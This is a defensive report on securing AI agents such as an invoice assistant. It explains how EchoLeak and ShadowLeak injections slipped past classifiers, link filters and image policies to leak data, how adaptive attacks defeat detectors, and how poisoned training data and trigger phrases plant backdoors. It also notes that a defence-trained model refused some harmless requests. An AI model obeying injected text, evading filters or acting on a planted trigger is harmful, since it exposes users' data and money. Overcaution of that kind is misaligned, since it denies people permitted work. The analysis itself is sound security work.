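Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that a single e-mail from outside a company could make Copilot leak the company's data, and they reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. The flaw is known as EchoLeak and is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of vulnerabilities. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack using Aim's disclosure.

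Copilot could read the e-mails and files that the employee using it could open, so all of these were within reach. The attacker needed no account and no access to Copilot. Microsoft had anticipated prompt injection and installed several safeguards, and the attack got past each of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The attacker's e-mail read like a normal request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
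- An output filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link and missed a less common one.
- A link still needs somebody to click on it. The e-mail therefore had Copilot put an image in its answer, with the stolen data in the image's web address. The chat window tried to load the image automatically, which would send the data to the attacker.
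- A browser policy blocked images from unapproved domains. One approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, and it passed the data on.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link or an attachment. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the e-mail, but asking questions is a normal use of Copilot.

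Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after it was reported, and customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production system. Since Microsoft said it knew of no attack on a customer, they are referring to a demonstration by researchers.

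They also report that Microsoft now removes less common links and embedded images from external content, and reportedly offers ways to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These changes limit what content reaches Copilot and what data can leave it, but none of them enables the model to distinguish instructions from information.

A similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, called ShadowLeak, was harder for a customer to notice. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that hidden text in an e-mail told the agent to look for sensitive data in the user's Gmail account and then visit a web address that included the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored its own computers and network might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

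### Training the model to rank its instructions

Some defences change the model itself. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI proposed the best-known version in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They ranked the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results, then generated training examples in which lower-ranking text contained an instruction. They trained the model to follow that instruction if it was compatible with higher-ranking ones, and to answer as if the instruction were absent if it conflicted with them. The resulting model resisted attacks much better, though it also refused some harmless requests.

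This kind of training makes a model less likely to obey an injected instruction, but it cannot prevent this entirely. The model still has to determine the rank of each piece of text, and Ye and colleagues found that it relies heavily on style to do so. It may therefore give an e-mail that reads like a system prompt some of a system prompt's authority.

Developers now publish measurements of how well their models resist prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports tests with an automated attacker that adjusts its wording to the model's responses. In the coding tests, no attack succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning switched on and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. With safeguards, an attacker who could make 200 attempts still succeeded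 in 57.1 per cent of the test scenarios. A buyer who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a computer.

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes training an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its browser agent. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted e-mail and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the model against such attacks, but it expects that prompt injection, like fraud, will never be completely solved.

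### Filters that look for attacks

A filter is usually a second, smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks whatever looks like an injection. Companies like filters because they can add one to an existing agent without rebuilding it. Filters are also good at stopping crude attacks copied from the internet.

Filters look for signs of an attack, so an attacker can evade them by removing those signs, as EchoLeak illustrates. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. NIST points out that detectors based on language models can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they are meant to protect.

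Published success rates for filters and training-based defences can be far too optimistic, because researchers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences with methods adapted to each. Their automated attacks proposed a wording, measured how close it came to working, and used the result to improve the next one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of the twelve. Attacks also succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of the four commercial or open-source detectors tested, and 71 per cent of the time against the fourth. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants, and the human attackers defeated every defence they faced.

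These conditions were demanding for the defences. An outsider who sends one e-mail to an accounts department gets no score back and can't try thousands of wordings on the live system. But he can practise on his own copy of the system, so a company should expect a serious attacker to do much better than a test with a fixed list of attacks suggests.

Filters also make an agent less useful. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office, travel and banking tasks in which some of the material they read contains injections. With GPT-4o, a detector cut the attack success rate to about 8 per cent. But it also threw out so much harmless material that the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking fell from 69 to 41 per cent. Both the model and the detector are old now, and newer detectors may raise fewer false alarms.

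When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low rate of false alarms can stop far more legitimate messages than attacks. Suppose the accounts department receives 1,000 e-mails a day and the filter wrongly stops 1 per cent of them. That is 10 a day, or 200 in a month of 20 working days. If the filter also catches one real injection that month, the staff have to release about 200 legitimate messages for that one attack, and they will probably stop reading each message carefully.

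### Architectures that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

The third family of defences restricts what a model can do if it follows injected instructions. One of the most complete examples is CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL uses two models and an ordinary program that runs between them. The first model sees the user's request but none of the material the agent will fetch. It writes a short program that sets out the steps. For the invoice assistant, the program might look like this:

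```
mails    = search_mail("Hartmann")
invoice  = extract(mails, fields = [number, amount])
supplier = lookup_supplier("Hartmann")
pay(account = supplier.account, amount = invoice.amount)
```

The second model carries out the `extract` step. It reads the e-mails and returns the requested fields, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and records where each value came from. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks those origins against a policy. A policy for `pay` could require that the account number come from the company's supplier records, and that a person approve any amount taken from an e-mail.

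The attacker's passage can now do little. It may well fool the second model, but that model can only return a number and an amount. The passage cannadd a step, because the program was complete before anybody opened the e-mail, and it cannot change the account, because the program doesn't take the account from the e-mail. It can still inflate the amount, so the policy has to cover that. If the first model had written a program that did take the account number from the e-mail, the interpreter would have stopped the payment because of where the number came from.

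In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues say the security of those completed tasks is provable. The guarantee comes from the system's structure, so it holds however cleverly an attacker words an e-mail, provided the policies and the interpreter are correct.

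Someone has to write CaMeL's policies, and if a policy requires approval too often, people learn to approve everything. CaMeL also does not stop some attacks. If the employee asks for a summary of Hartmann's e-mails, an injected sentence can make the summary false without changing any tool call, and the employee may then make the wrong payment by hand.

Some jobs also make it impossible to write the program in advance. The steps for "Pay the Hartmann invoice" are predictable, but the steps for "Deal with whatever is in the inbox" depend on what the e-mails ask for. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six designs that give up flexibility in different ways. In the strictest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built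 on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for specific jobs. This suits accounts departments fairly well, since paying invoices is a specific job.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers who have dealt with SQL injection tend to expect prompt injection to become rare in the same way. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and by David C's account it peaked around 2010, when few websites had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins and data leaks led to better defaults, and SQL injection is now rare on websites. Parameterised queries remove the cause by keeping a visitor's input separate from the command.

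He argues that a language model has no such separation to enforce, so he proposes treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check on whose behalf it is acting. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says the sensible aim is to make attacks less likely and less damaging. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model, and he warns buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

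CaMeL arguably gives the system something close to a parameterised query, even if the model cannot have one. Its first model fixes the structure of the task before untrusted text arrives, so the text can only fill gaps, as a visitor's input does in a database query. This is compatible with the advice of David C, who recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model and cites the work on CaMeL and the design patterns as early examples.

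The comparison fails for some of the tasks people give agents. Web developers lose almost nothing by using parameterised queries, because a web shop never needs a visitor to write database commands. But people who use agents often want them to follow instructions in a document. For example, an employee may forward a letter from the tax office and ask the assistant to do what it requires. Separating instructions from data cannot help in such cases, so the company has to decide which senders it trusts and for which actions.

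David C relays a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the invoice assistant from paying anything after it had opened an e-mail from outside. The company could comply by having one model read the mail and fill in a form, and a separate program without access to the mail check the form and then make the payment. This is a simplified version of CaMeL that an ordinary software team could build.

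### What the standards ask for

ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2025), the European baseline, mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software, but none of its numbered provisions mentions it. The closest provision is a general one that requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". No current agent that acts on e-mail could meet a literal reading of this requirement, since some attacks will succeed. The standard acknowledges elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

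ETSI's provision on input requires developers, operators and data custodians to "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs when designing the model", and to repeat this when they revise the model after feedback or continuous learning. This wording fits training data well, but it is a stretch to apply it to an e-mail that arrives long after the design is finished. ETSI also says that threat modelling should address AI-specific attacks, but its three examples, data poisoning and two methods of extracting information about training data, do not include prompt injection.

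A less prominent provision may be more useful to a buyer. It requires developers to tell system operators about any threat they identify but cannot resolve, and operators must then tell users. Judging by developers' own system cards, prompt injection is such a threat. A vendor's claim of conformity is therefore hard to defend if the vendor has never told its customers about prompt injection.

ISO/IEC 27090 treats prompt injection as a separate threat. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an independent consultancy's description of the standard, the standard spends about a page on each threat, covering its nature, its consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. That is enough for a company to add prompt injection to its risk register, but a team designing a payment agent will need more detail.

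NIST's taxonomy lists mitigations from the first two families, such as training models to respect a hierarchy of trust, detecting injections and marking untrusted text. Its most useful advice concerns direct injection. Because models remain highly vulnerable, it suggests designing systems on the assumption that the model "can and will produce malicious output" when exposed to malicious people. CaMeL is based on the same reasoning, but the taxonomy doesn't require anyone to follow the advice.

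In its list for language-model applications, OWASP recommends restricting the model's privileges, filtering input and output, marking external content and having a person approve risky actions. It acknowledges that there may be no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection. Its newer list for agents adds the principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Under this principle, the invoice assistant should not be able to complete payments if it only needs to prepare them.

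The joint guidance from five countries' security agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, draws on all three families. The agencies ask for "robust input validation and sanitisation for all agent inputs", filters against injection and "a clear instruction hierarchy". They acknowledge that input controls only "partially mitigate" the risks. They also want explicit control flows that limit what an agent can plan, and human approval before high-impact actions. System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise, instructions injected through an e-mail could lead the agent to skip approval.

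The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invoice assistant can start payments on its own, which hardly fits that description, so a company that followed the guidance strictly would not deploy it in its present form, whatever filters it had bought.

### Can anyone validate a sentence?

"Validate input" is among the oldest rules in software security, and in ordinary software it has a clear meaning. The programmer specifies what an acceptable input looks like, and the program rejects everything else. An international bank account number, for example, has a fixed format, and a program can catch typing errors by converting it into a long number, dividing that by 97 and checking that the remainder is 1.

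An e-mail in German or English has no such specification. The closest equivalent would be a rule against instructions, but business letters are full of them, such as requests to pay by Friday, quote a reference or send the receipt to the Munich office. A validator that rejected all instructions would therefore reject most of the mail, and rejecting only malicious ones would require determining what the writer intended.

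However much filters improve, those that check only the text of a message cannot always tell a genuine request from a fraudulent one. For example, a company might receive two identically worded e-mails, one from its supplier Hartmann and one from a thief, saying that Hartmann has a new bank account and asking the company to use it from now on. The filter must treat both the same way, so it either blocks the genuine request or lets the thief's through. Checking that the account number is valid doesn't help, because the thief's number is valid too. The messages differ in who sent them and whether the claim is true, and the company can establish this only from outside the text, for example by calling Hartmann on a number it already has.

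Reddy and Gujral match each step of EchoLeak to controls in NIST's SP 800-53, and assign the e-mail's arrival to input validation, among others. This classification is reasonable, but it could suggest that better validation would have prevented the attack, when Microsoft already validated the input with a classifier built for the purpose. Two other controls they list, on information flow and boundary protection, fit the fault better, since Copilot's answer should never have been able to send data to an outside address. Their first proposal is a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text, which they implement by putting tags around the untrusted text and instructing the model to respect them. Such tags can help, as David C also notes, but they don't amount to a hard separation.

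A program can still meet parts of the rule. It can remove invisible characters and white-on-white text, reject unexpected file types and check whether a message came from Hartmann's mail domain. It can reduce an invoice to a few fields with fixed formats and compare each with the company's records. Most usefully, it can validate the payment call, which, unlike the e-mail, is a short structured message with an account, an amount and a reference. Validation in the old sense works here. The program checks that the account is on file and that the amount matches an order, and it sends any call that fails either check to a person.

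The standards mostly call for checks on what an agent reads, when they should focus on what it does. An auditor who checks a vendor against "apply checks and sanitisation" can establish that a filter exists, but a filter that catches one attack in ten would pass. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance comes closer, because it asks organisations to validate outputs and tool responses as well as control inputs. For the invoice assistant, a buyer could replace the phrase with a testable requirement that no text in an e-mail can cause a payment to an account that a member of staff has not already approved.

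## Stored prompts: system prompts, instruction files and conversation logs

A prompt injection adds a competing instruction to one task without changing the invoice assistant's stored instructions. The effect usually ends with that task unless the agent saves the injected instruction to memory. An attacker who can edit the stored instructions has an easier job, because the edit applies to every task and every employee until somebody notices it, and a filter on incoming mail won't detect it. Companies protect payment software against such changes with access rights, reviews and backups. Stored prompts need the same protection, but they look like ordinary documents and staff may treat them that way.

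| Stored prompts | Who can change them | If an outsider reads them | If someone alters them | If they disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts and templates (texts with gaps that the scaffolding fills in) | The vendor's developers, sometimes the company's administrators | Reveals rules, tools and any password someone put there | Every session runs under the altered rule | The assistant may run without its rules |
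| Instruction and skill files | The author, anyone who can write to the folder, sometimes the agent | Reveals procedures, such as who approves what | Every task that loads the file uses the altered procedure | The agent improvises |
| Conversation logs | The logging software and its administrators | Reveals supplier e-mails, bank details and whatever staff typed | Hides an attack or shifts the blame | Nobody can reconstruct why a payment went out |

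The loss of a stored prompt is easy to underestimate because a language model still produces an answer without it, whereas a conventional program that cannot find its rules file usually stops with an error. The scaffolding should therefore refuse to start when an expected file is missing.

### Why a system prompt cannot keep a secret or enforce a rule

Suppose the vendor writes the password for the invoice database into the system prompt so that the model can include it in tool calls. The model can then reproduce the password, as it can anything else in its context window. A user can ask for the instructions directly or for a French translation of them. The vendor can train the model to refuse and can filter its answers for the exact password, but the filter would miss a password spelled backwards. It is much safer to keep the password in the scaffolding, which makes the tool calls anyway,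 so that the model never receives it.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Keeping the wording confidential achieves little, because attackers can work out many of the rules by making requests and seeing what happens. Someone who asks the invoice assistant to pay €4,900 and then €5,100 will soon find the approval limit.

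In one of OWASP's examples, a bank chatbot's system prompt mentions a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Reading the prompt helps an attacker bypass the limit only if nothing outside the prompt enforces it. OWASP therefore considers the main risk to be the developer's reliance on the model to enforce the limit, and the disclosure to be secondary.

Disclosing a stored prompt can do some harm even when code enforces every rule in it. A criminal who learns that an assistant pays invoices under €5,000 without approval can send invoices for €4,900, which will be paid even if the limit is correctly enforced.

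OWASP wants access checks done outside the model, in software that gives the same result every time and that an auditor can inspect. When tasks need different levels of access, it recommends using separate agents and giving each only the rights it needs. An accounts department, for example, could have one agent that answers questions about invoices and has no payment tool, and another that prepares payments.

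It also recommends avoiding system prompts for controlling behaviour "where possible". Taken literally, this would rule out most uses of a system prompt, so a more workable reading is that the prompt can set the tone, format and order of work, but any rule whose breach would cost money must also be enforced in code.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok's answers that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 16 May 2025) reported that xAI said it had investigated and reversed the change. The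 company's statement did not include the number of affected answers.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got around it. It was also the second such episode that year. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee's unapproved change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in presenting the changes as the work of individuals. On either account, though, a small edit to a text file changed a public product without the company's approval.

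xAI promised additional checks on employees' changes, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Newsday found among the published instructions a line that told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". Publication is consistent with OWASP's advice, since a prompt without secrets can be public. It is weak protection against tampering, however, because readers see the copy that xAI publishes and cannot tell whether the production system uses the same text. An automatic comparison inside the company, between the prompt in use and the last approved version, would catch an unreviewed edit within minutes, as long as the person who made the edit could not switch off the comparison.

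Grok's answers were public, so users noticed the change quickly. A similar edit to the invoice assistant could add one sentence instructing the model to treat new bank details in supplier e-mails as approved. Nobody would notice until Hartmann asked about its missing payment.

### Instruction files have more authors

A small team typically edits a vendor's system prompt, while an instruction file may have many authors. For example, a consultant might write the guide to the month-end closing, the accounts manager might add a paragraph, and a colleague might copy it to another folder. Any of them can change how the assistant handles payments without thinking of it as a software change. Reviewers of a skill file have to read the full text, because they can't spot an altered sentence from the short description.

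The agent may also be able to edit its instruction files. If it has a tool for writing documents and can reach the instruction folder, an e-mail containing injected instructions can make it add a line to those files. The attack then affects every later task that loads the changed file, instead of ending with the current task. The company can easily prevent this by giving the agent read-only access to the folder. Instruction files in packages from outside suppliers bring further risks, which belong with those of the agent's other software.

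### What a conversation log gives away

An investigator needs a full log to trace a payment back to the e-mail that led to it, but a full log is also a convenient target for a thief because it holds the relevant parts of the mailbox, the invoice records and the staff's requests in one place.

On 29 January 2025 the security firm Wiz reported that it had found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's own systems. Software writes many log lines for each request, so the number of conversations was far smaller. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz contacted it, and there is no public evidence of whether anyone else copied the data first. Copying it would have required no knowledge of language models, and ordinary access control would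 have prevented it.

Logs can also pass an attack from one agent to another. If a second agent summarises the logs each week, it will read every injected instruction the first one received. It should therefore treat the logs as untrusted text, even though they come from the company's own server. An intruder may also want to erase evidence of the attack, so the company should keep logs where neither the agent nor its usual administrators can rewrite them.

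### Principle 5 of the ETSI baseline: protecting assets

Two of the thirteen principles in the European baseline, EN 304 223, directly concern stored prompts. ETSI calls Principle 5 "Identify, track and protect the assets". In the table, "custodians" are data custodians and "operators" are system operators.

| Provision | Who | What they do | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-1 | Developers, custodians, operators | Keep a full inventory of assets and the connections between them | Shall |
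| 5.2.1-2 | Developers, custodians, operators | Have processes and tools to track, authenticate, version and secure assets | Shall |
| 5.2.1-3 | Operators | Adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems | Shall |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | Operators | Ensure that they can restore a known good state | Should |
| 5.2.1-4 | Developers, custodians, operators, end-users | Protect sensitive data, such as training or test data, from unauthorised access | Shall |
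| 5.2.1-4.1 | Developers, custodians, operators | Check and sanitise data and inputs when designing the model, and again at certain revisions | Shall |
| 5.2.1-4.2 | Developers | Protect confidential training data and model weights in proportion to the risk | Shall |

Most of these are firm requirements, but none mentions prompts, and ETSI does not define "asset". A vendor could therefore keep a complete inventory of its models and datasets, leave out every instruction file, and still argue that it had met the principle.

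The argument would be weak, because ETSI's guide to the provisions, TR 104 128 from May 2025, does treat prompts as assets. In its example of a chatbot, only data scientists can access the system prompt and prompt templates. They log in with more than one factor, and every update goes through an automated release process. The company also backs up its system prompts and templates and encrypts its chat logs. Its recovery plan includes a way to switch off automated answers while staff repair the system. These measures would all suit the invoice assistant, but they are only examples, and a vendor can ignore them without breaching the standard.

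### Principle 8: documenting data, models and prompts

Principle 8 has prompts in its title, and its provisions apply to developers alone.

| Provision | What developers do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1 | Document the system design and maintenance plans, with an audit trail | Shall |
| 5.2.4-1 | Make these documents available to operators and custodians | Should |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Include data sources, intended scope, limitations, guardrails, retention time, review frequency and likely failures | Should |
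| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release cryptographic hashes for model components that others receive | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2 | Document the origin and use of public training data | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Record at least the source of training data and the date and time of collection | Should |
| 5.2.4-3 | Keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works | Should |
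| 5.2.4-3 | Share that log with operators and end-users | Can |

The only provision about prompts is a recommendation, and showing the log to customers is optional. Under Principle 8 alone, a vendor could change the sentence about the €5,000 limit, keep no record of the change, and still conform.

Two other provisions in the standard make this harder to defend. ETSI's Principle 2 requires developers to create an audit trail that includes "lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts". It is hard to see how anyone could document a prompt's life cycle without recording its changes. Principle 3 requires developers and operators to examine the security risks whenever they introduce or update a setting or configuration option. Principle 8 counts system prompts as configuration, so developers apparently have to analyse the risk of a prompt change but need not log it.

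An auditor could decide either way, because ETSI's guide does not explain how to verify conformity. That is left to a separate specification, TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to the government news service Wired-Gov. Until instructions for assessors resolve the conflict, a buyer who wants a change log should require one in the contract.

ETSI counts anyone who creates or adapts an AI system as a developer, and one organisation can have several roles. A company that writes its own month-end instructions has arguably adapted the assistant. It would then have the developer's duties for those files, though the accounts department that wrote them may not realise it.

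### The ISO standards

ISO/IEC 27090 covers prompts mainly as something that could be stolen. According to ISO27001security, its treatment of model theft includes a model's training data and prompts as well as the model itself. ISO27001security also criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks from outside and largely disregarding accidents and insiders. If that is correct, the standard gives little help with a case like Grok's, where the suspect worked for the company, or with an employee who deletes an instruction file by mistake.

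ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, has a control for event logs. The organisation decides at which stages of the system's life to keep logs, but must keep them at least while the system is in use. The control does not specify whether an entry must contain the full prompt, and the organisation chooses its own retention period. None of the standard's controls mentions prompts, so a company that wants its certificate to cover them must add them to its own list of resources.

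### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, which lets customers quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0, both from 2024, cover AI as well as conventional software. CycloneDX has a "model card" with fields for training datasets, input and output formats, performance and limitations, and SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and datasets. Neither version has a dedicated field for prompts.

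A vendor can work around this by listing its system prompt as an ordinary file, with a version number and a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one word of the prompt produces a different hash, so the customer could detect a change without seeing the text. This should suit vendors who consider their prompts valuable. But the customer's software cannot distinguish prompts from other files unless both sides agree on a label, and two vendors may well choose different labels.

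ETSI's guide recommends a signed CycloneDX list in one example, where a small organisation publishes its own model and the list covers that model's dependencies. The guide marks the provision on hashes "not applicable" for the chatbot, which is the example closest to the invoice assistant.

### A record of one prompt change

Suppose the accounts manager complains that the assistant asks for approval too often, and the vendor edits the system prompt. ETSI's guide suggests that the log entry for a change should include details such as the date, the user's identity and a description. The table lists the further details an investigator would need.

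| Field | Entry | Named in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 November 2026, in use from 14:10 | Yes, the date |
| Author | User ID of the vendor's developer | Yes |
| Description | "Clarified approval rule" | Yes |
| Old text | Never pay more than €5,000 without approval. | No |
| New text | Never pay more than €5,000 without approval, except to regular suppliers. | No |
| Reason | Accounts manager's request, with its ticket number | No |
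| Reviewer | User ID of a second person | No |
| Tests | Model version, test set and results | No |
| Versions | 41 replaced by 42, with the hash of each | No |
| Signature | Reviewer's digital signature on version 42 | No |

An entry with only the three suggested fields would look harmless. The exact wording shows that the change removed the approval limit for anyone the model takes to be a regular supplier, including a thief writing in Hartmann's name. The fuller record would not have stopped a careless reviewer from approving that sentence, but it would let somebody find the mistake and go back to version 41.

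Someone who can replace the prompt file can probably also replace a hash stored next to it. Creating a digital signature requires a secret key, which the reviewer can keep elsewhere. The scaffolding can then check the signature each time it loads the file and refuse an unsigned version. EN 304 223 does not require this for prompts. Its provision on hashes covers "model components", which do not obviously include system prompts.

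Version numbers are much more useful if the conversation log records them too. If the company discovers the bad sentence in January, it can then list every payment the assistant started under version 42. Without version numbers in the log, it has to match payments to prompt versions by date, which is unreliable if the vendor released the new version to some customers earlier than others.

### How long to keep logs, and who may read them

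ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions to support compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities, but only recommends that they analyse those logs. If an e-mail causes an agent to make a payment call, the call is clearly a system action, but the e-mail may not be. An operator could therefore meet the requirement by logging each payment without the text that prompted it.

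The standard also sets no retention period. For the invoice assistant, 30 days would be too short. If Hartmann gives its customers 30 days to pay and sends a reminder a week later, the company will learn of the misdirected payment after it has deleted the evidence. The EU AI Act requires those who provide or use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but the invoice assistant is not a high-risk system. Under European data protection law, a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs them. One reasonable compromise is to keep payment calls, prompt versions and hashes for years, and the full text of e-mails for some months.

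ETSI requires operators to securely delete the applicable data and configuration details when they shut a system down. The standard does not mention keeping a copy for investigations, so a company that replaces its assistant in December and promptly follows this provision could destroy the only record of a fraud from November.

Access is a little better covered. Operators must protect sensitive data, and the guide applies this requirement to chat logs. They must also tell end-users where their data are stored and how the data are used, for example whether employees or partners review them. In the invoice example, the end-users are the accounts staff. Hartmann's employees never use the assistant, so this provision does not entitle them to any information, even though their names, e-mails and bank details make up much of the log.

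## Poisoned data: training sets, retrieval stores and agent memory

A conversation log can become training data, and a supplier's letter can end up in the folder that the invoice assistant searches. Planting malicious material in either place is data poisoning. Unlike most injected instructions, poisoned data can take effect months later, in a task the attacker knows nothing about, when the e-mail that brought it in may already have been deleted.

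Poisoned material can reach the assistant through its training, its retrieval store or its memory. The table lists the two stages of training separately because poisoning takes much more work to clean up at one stage than at the other.

| Route | Who can write to it | How long the effect lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Anyone who can publish on a website that the developer collects | The life of the model and of models built on it, though later clean training may weaken it | Retrain without the poison, or replace the model |
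| Fine-tuning set | Staff, contractors, and outsiders whose messages are in reused logs | Until the company replaces the fine-tuned version | Clean the set and fine-tune the original model again |
| Retrieval store | Everyone who can add a document, and suppliers whose papers the staff file | Until somebody deletes the document | Delete the document and every passage copied from it |
| Agent memory | The agent, and so indirectly anyone whose text it reads; often users too | Until the note expires or somebody deletes it | Delete the note, then trace what the agent did and wrote because of it |

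### How poison gets into a model

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, software processes billions of words and adjusts the model's weights so that the model predicts each next token slightly better. The finished weights reflect all that text, but no passage is stored in one place where an engineer could find and delete it.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker writes training documents that pair a rare trigger phrase with the behaviour the attacker wants. Ordinary text rarely contains the phrase, so training on it does little to weaken the association.

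Much training text comes from the public web, where planting material can be cheap. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI and cyber agencies from four countries, describes two methods. The first, "split-view poisoning", exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses. Some of the domains listed have expired, so an attacker can buy them and change what the addresses deliver. Buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one image dataset it cost as little as $60. In the second method, "frontrunning", the attacker edits Wikipedia just before one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so the snapshot keeps the edits even if volunteers correct the live page an hour later. The agencies cite an analysis estimating that up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia could be poisoned this way.

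### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text to poison a model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) still recorded the amount of poison in each study as a percentage. Under that assumption, large models are safer because they are trained on more text, so an attacker has to plant many more documents to reach the same percentage.

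Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each set of training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

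Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They considered a rise of 50 a noticeable breakdown.

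The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was as easy to poison as the smallest, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

To test whether the result was specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues also trained a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly on the amount of clean text between them.

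### Why a percentage misses the attack

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, their share of the training text was therefore

(250 × 1,680) / (13,000,000,000 × 20) = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016 per cent

or about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent. The percentage fell by a factor of more than 20 while the attack worked equally well.

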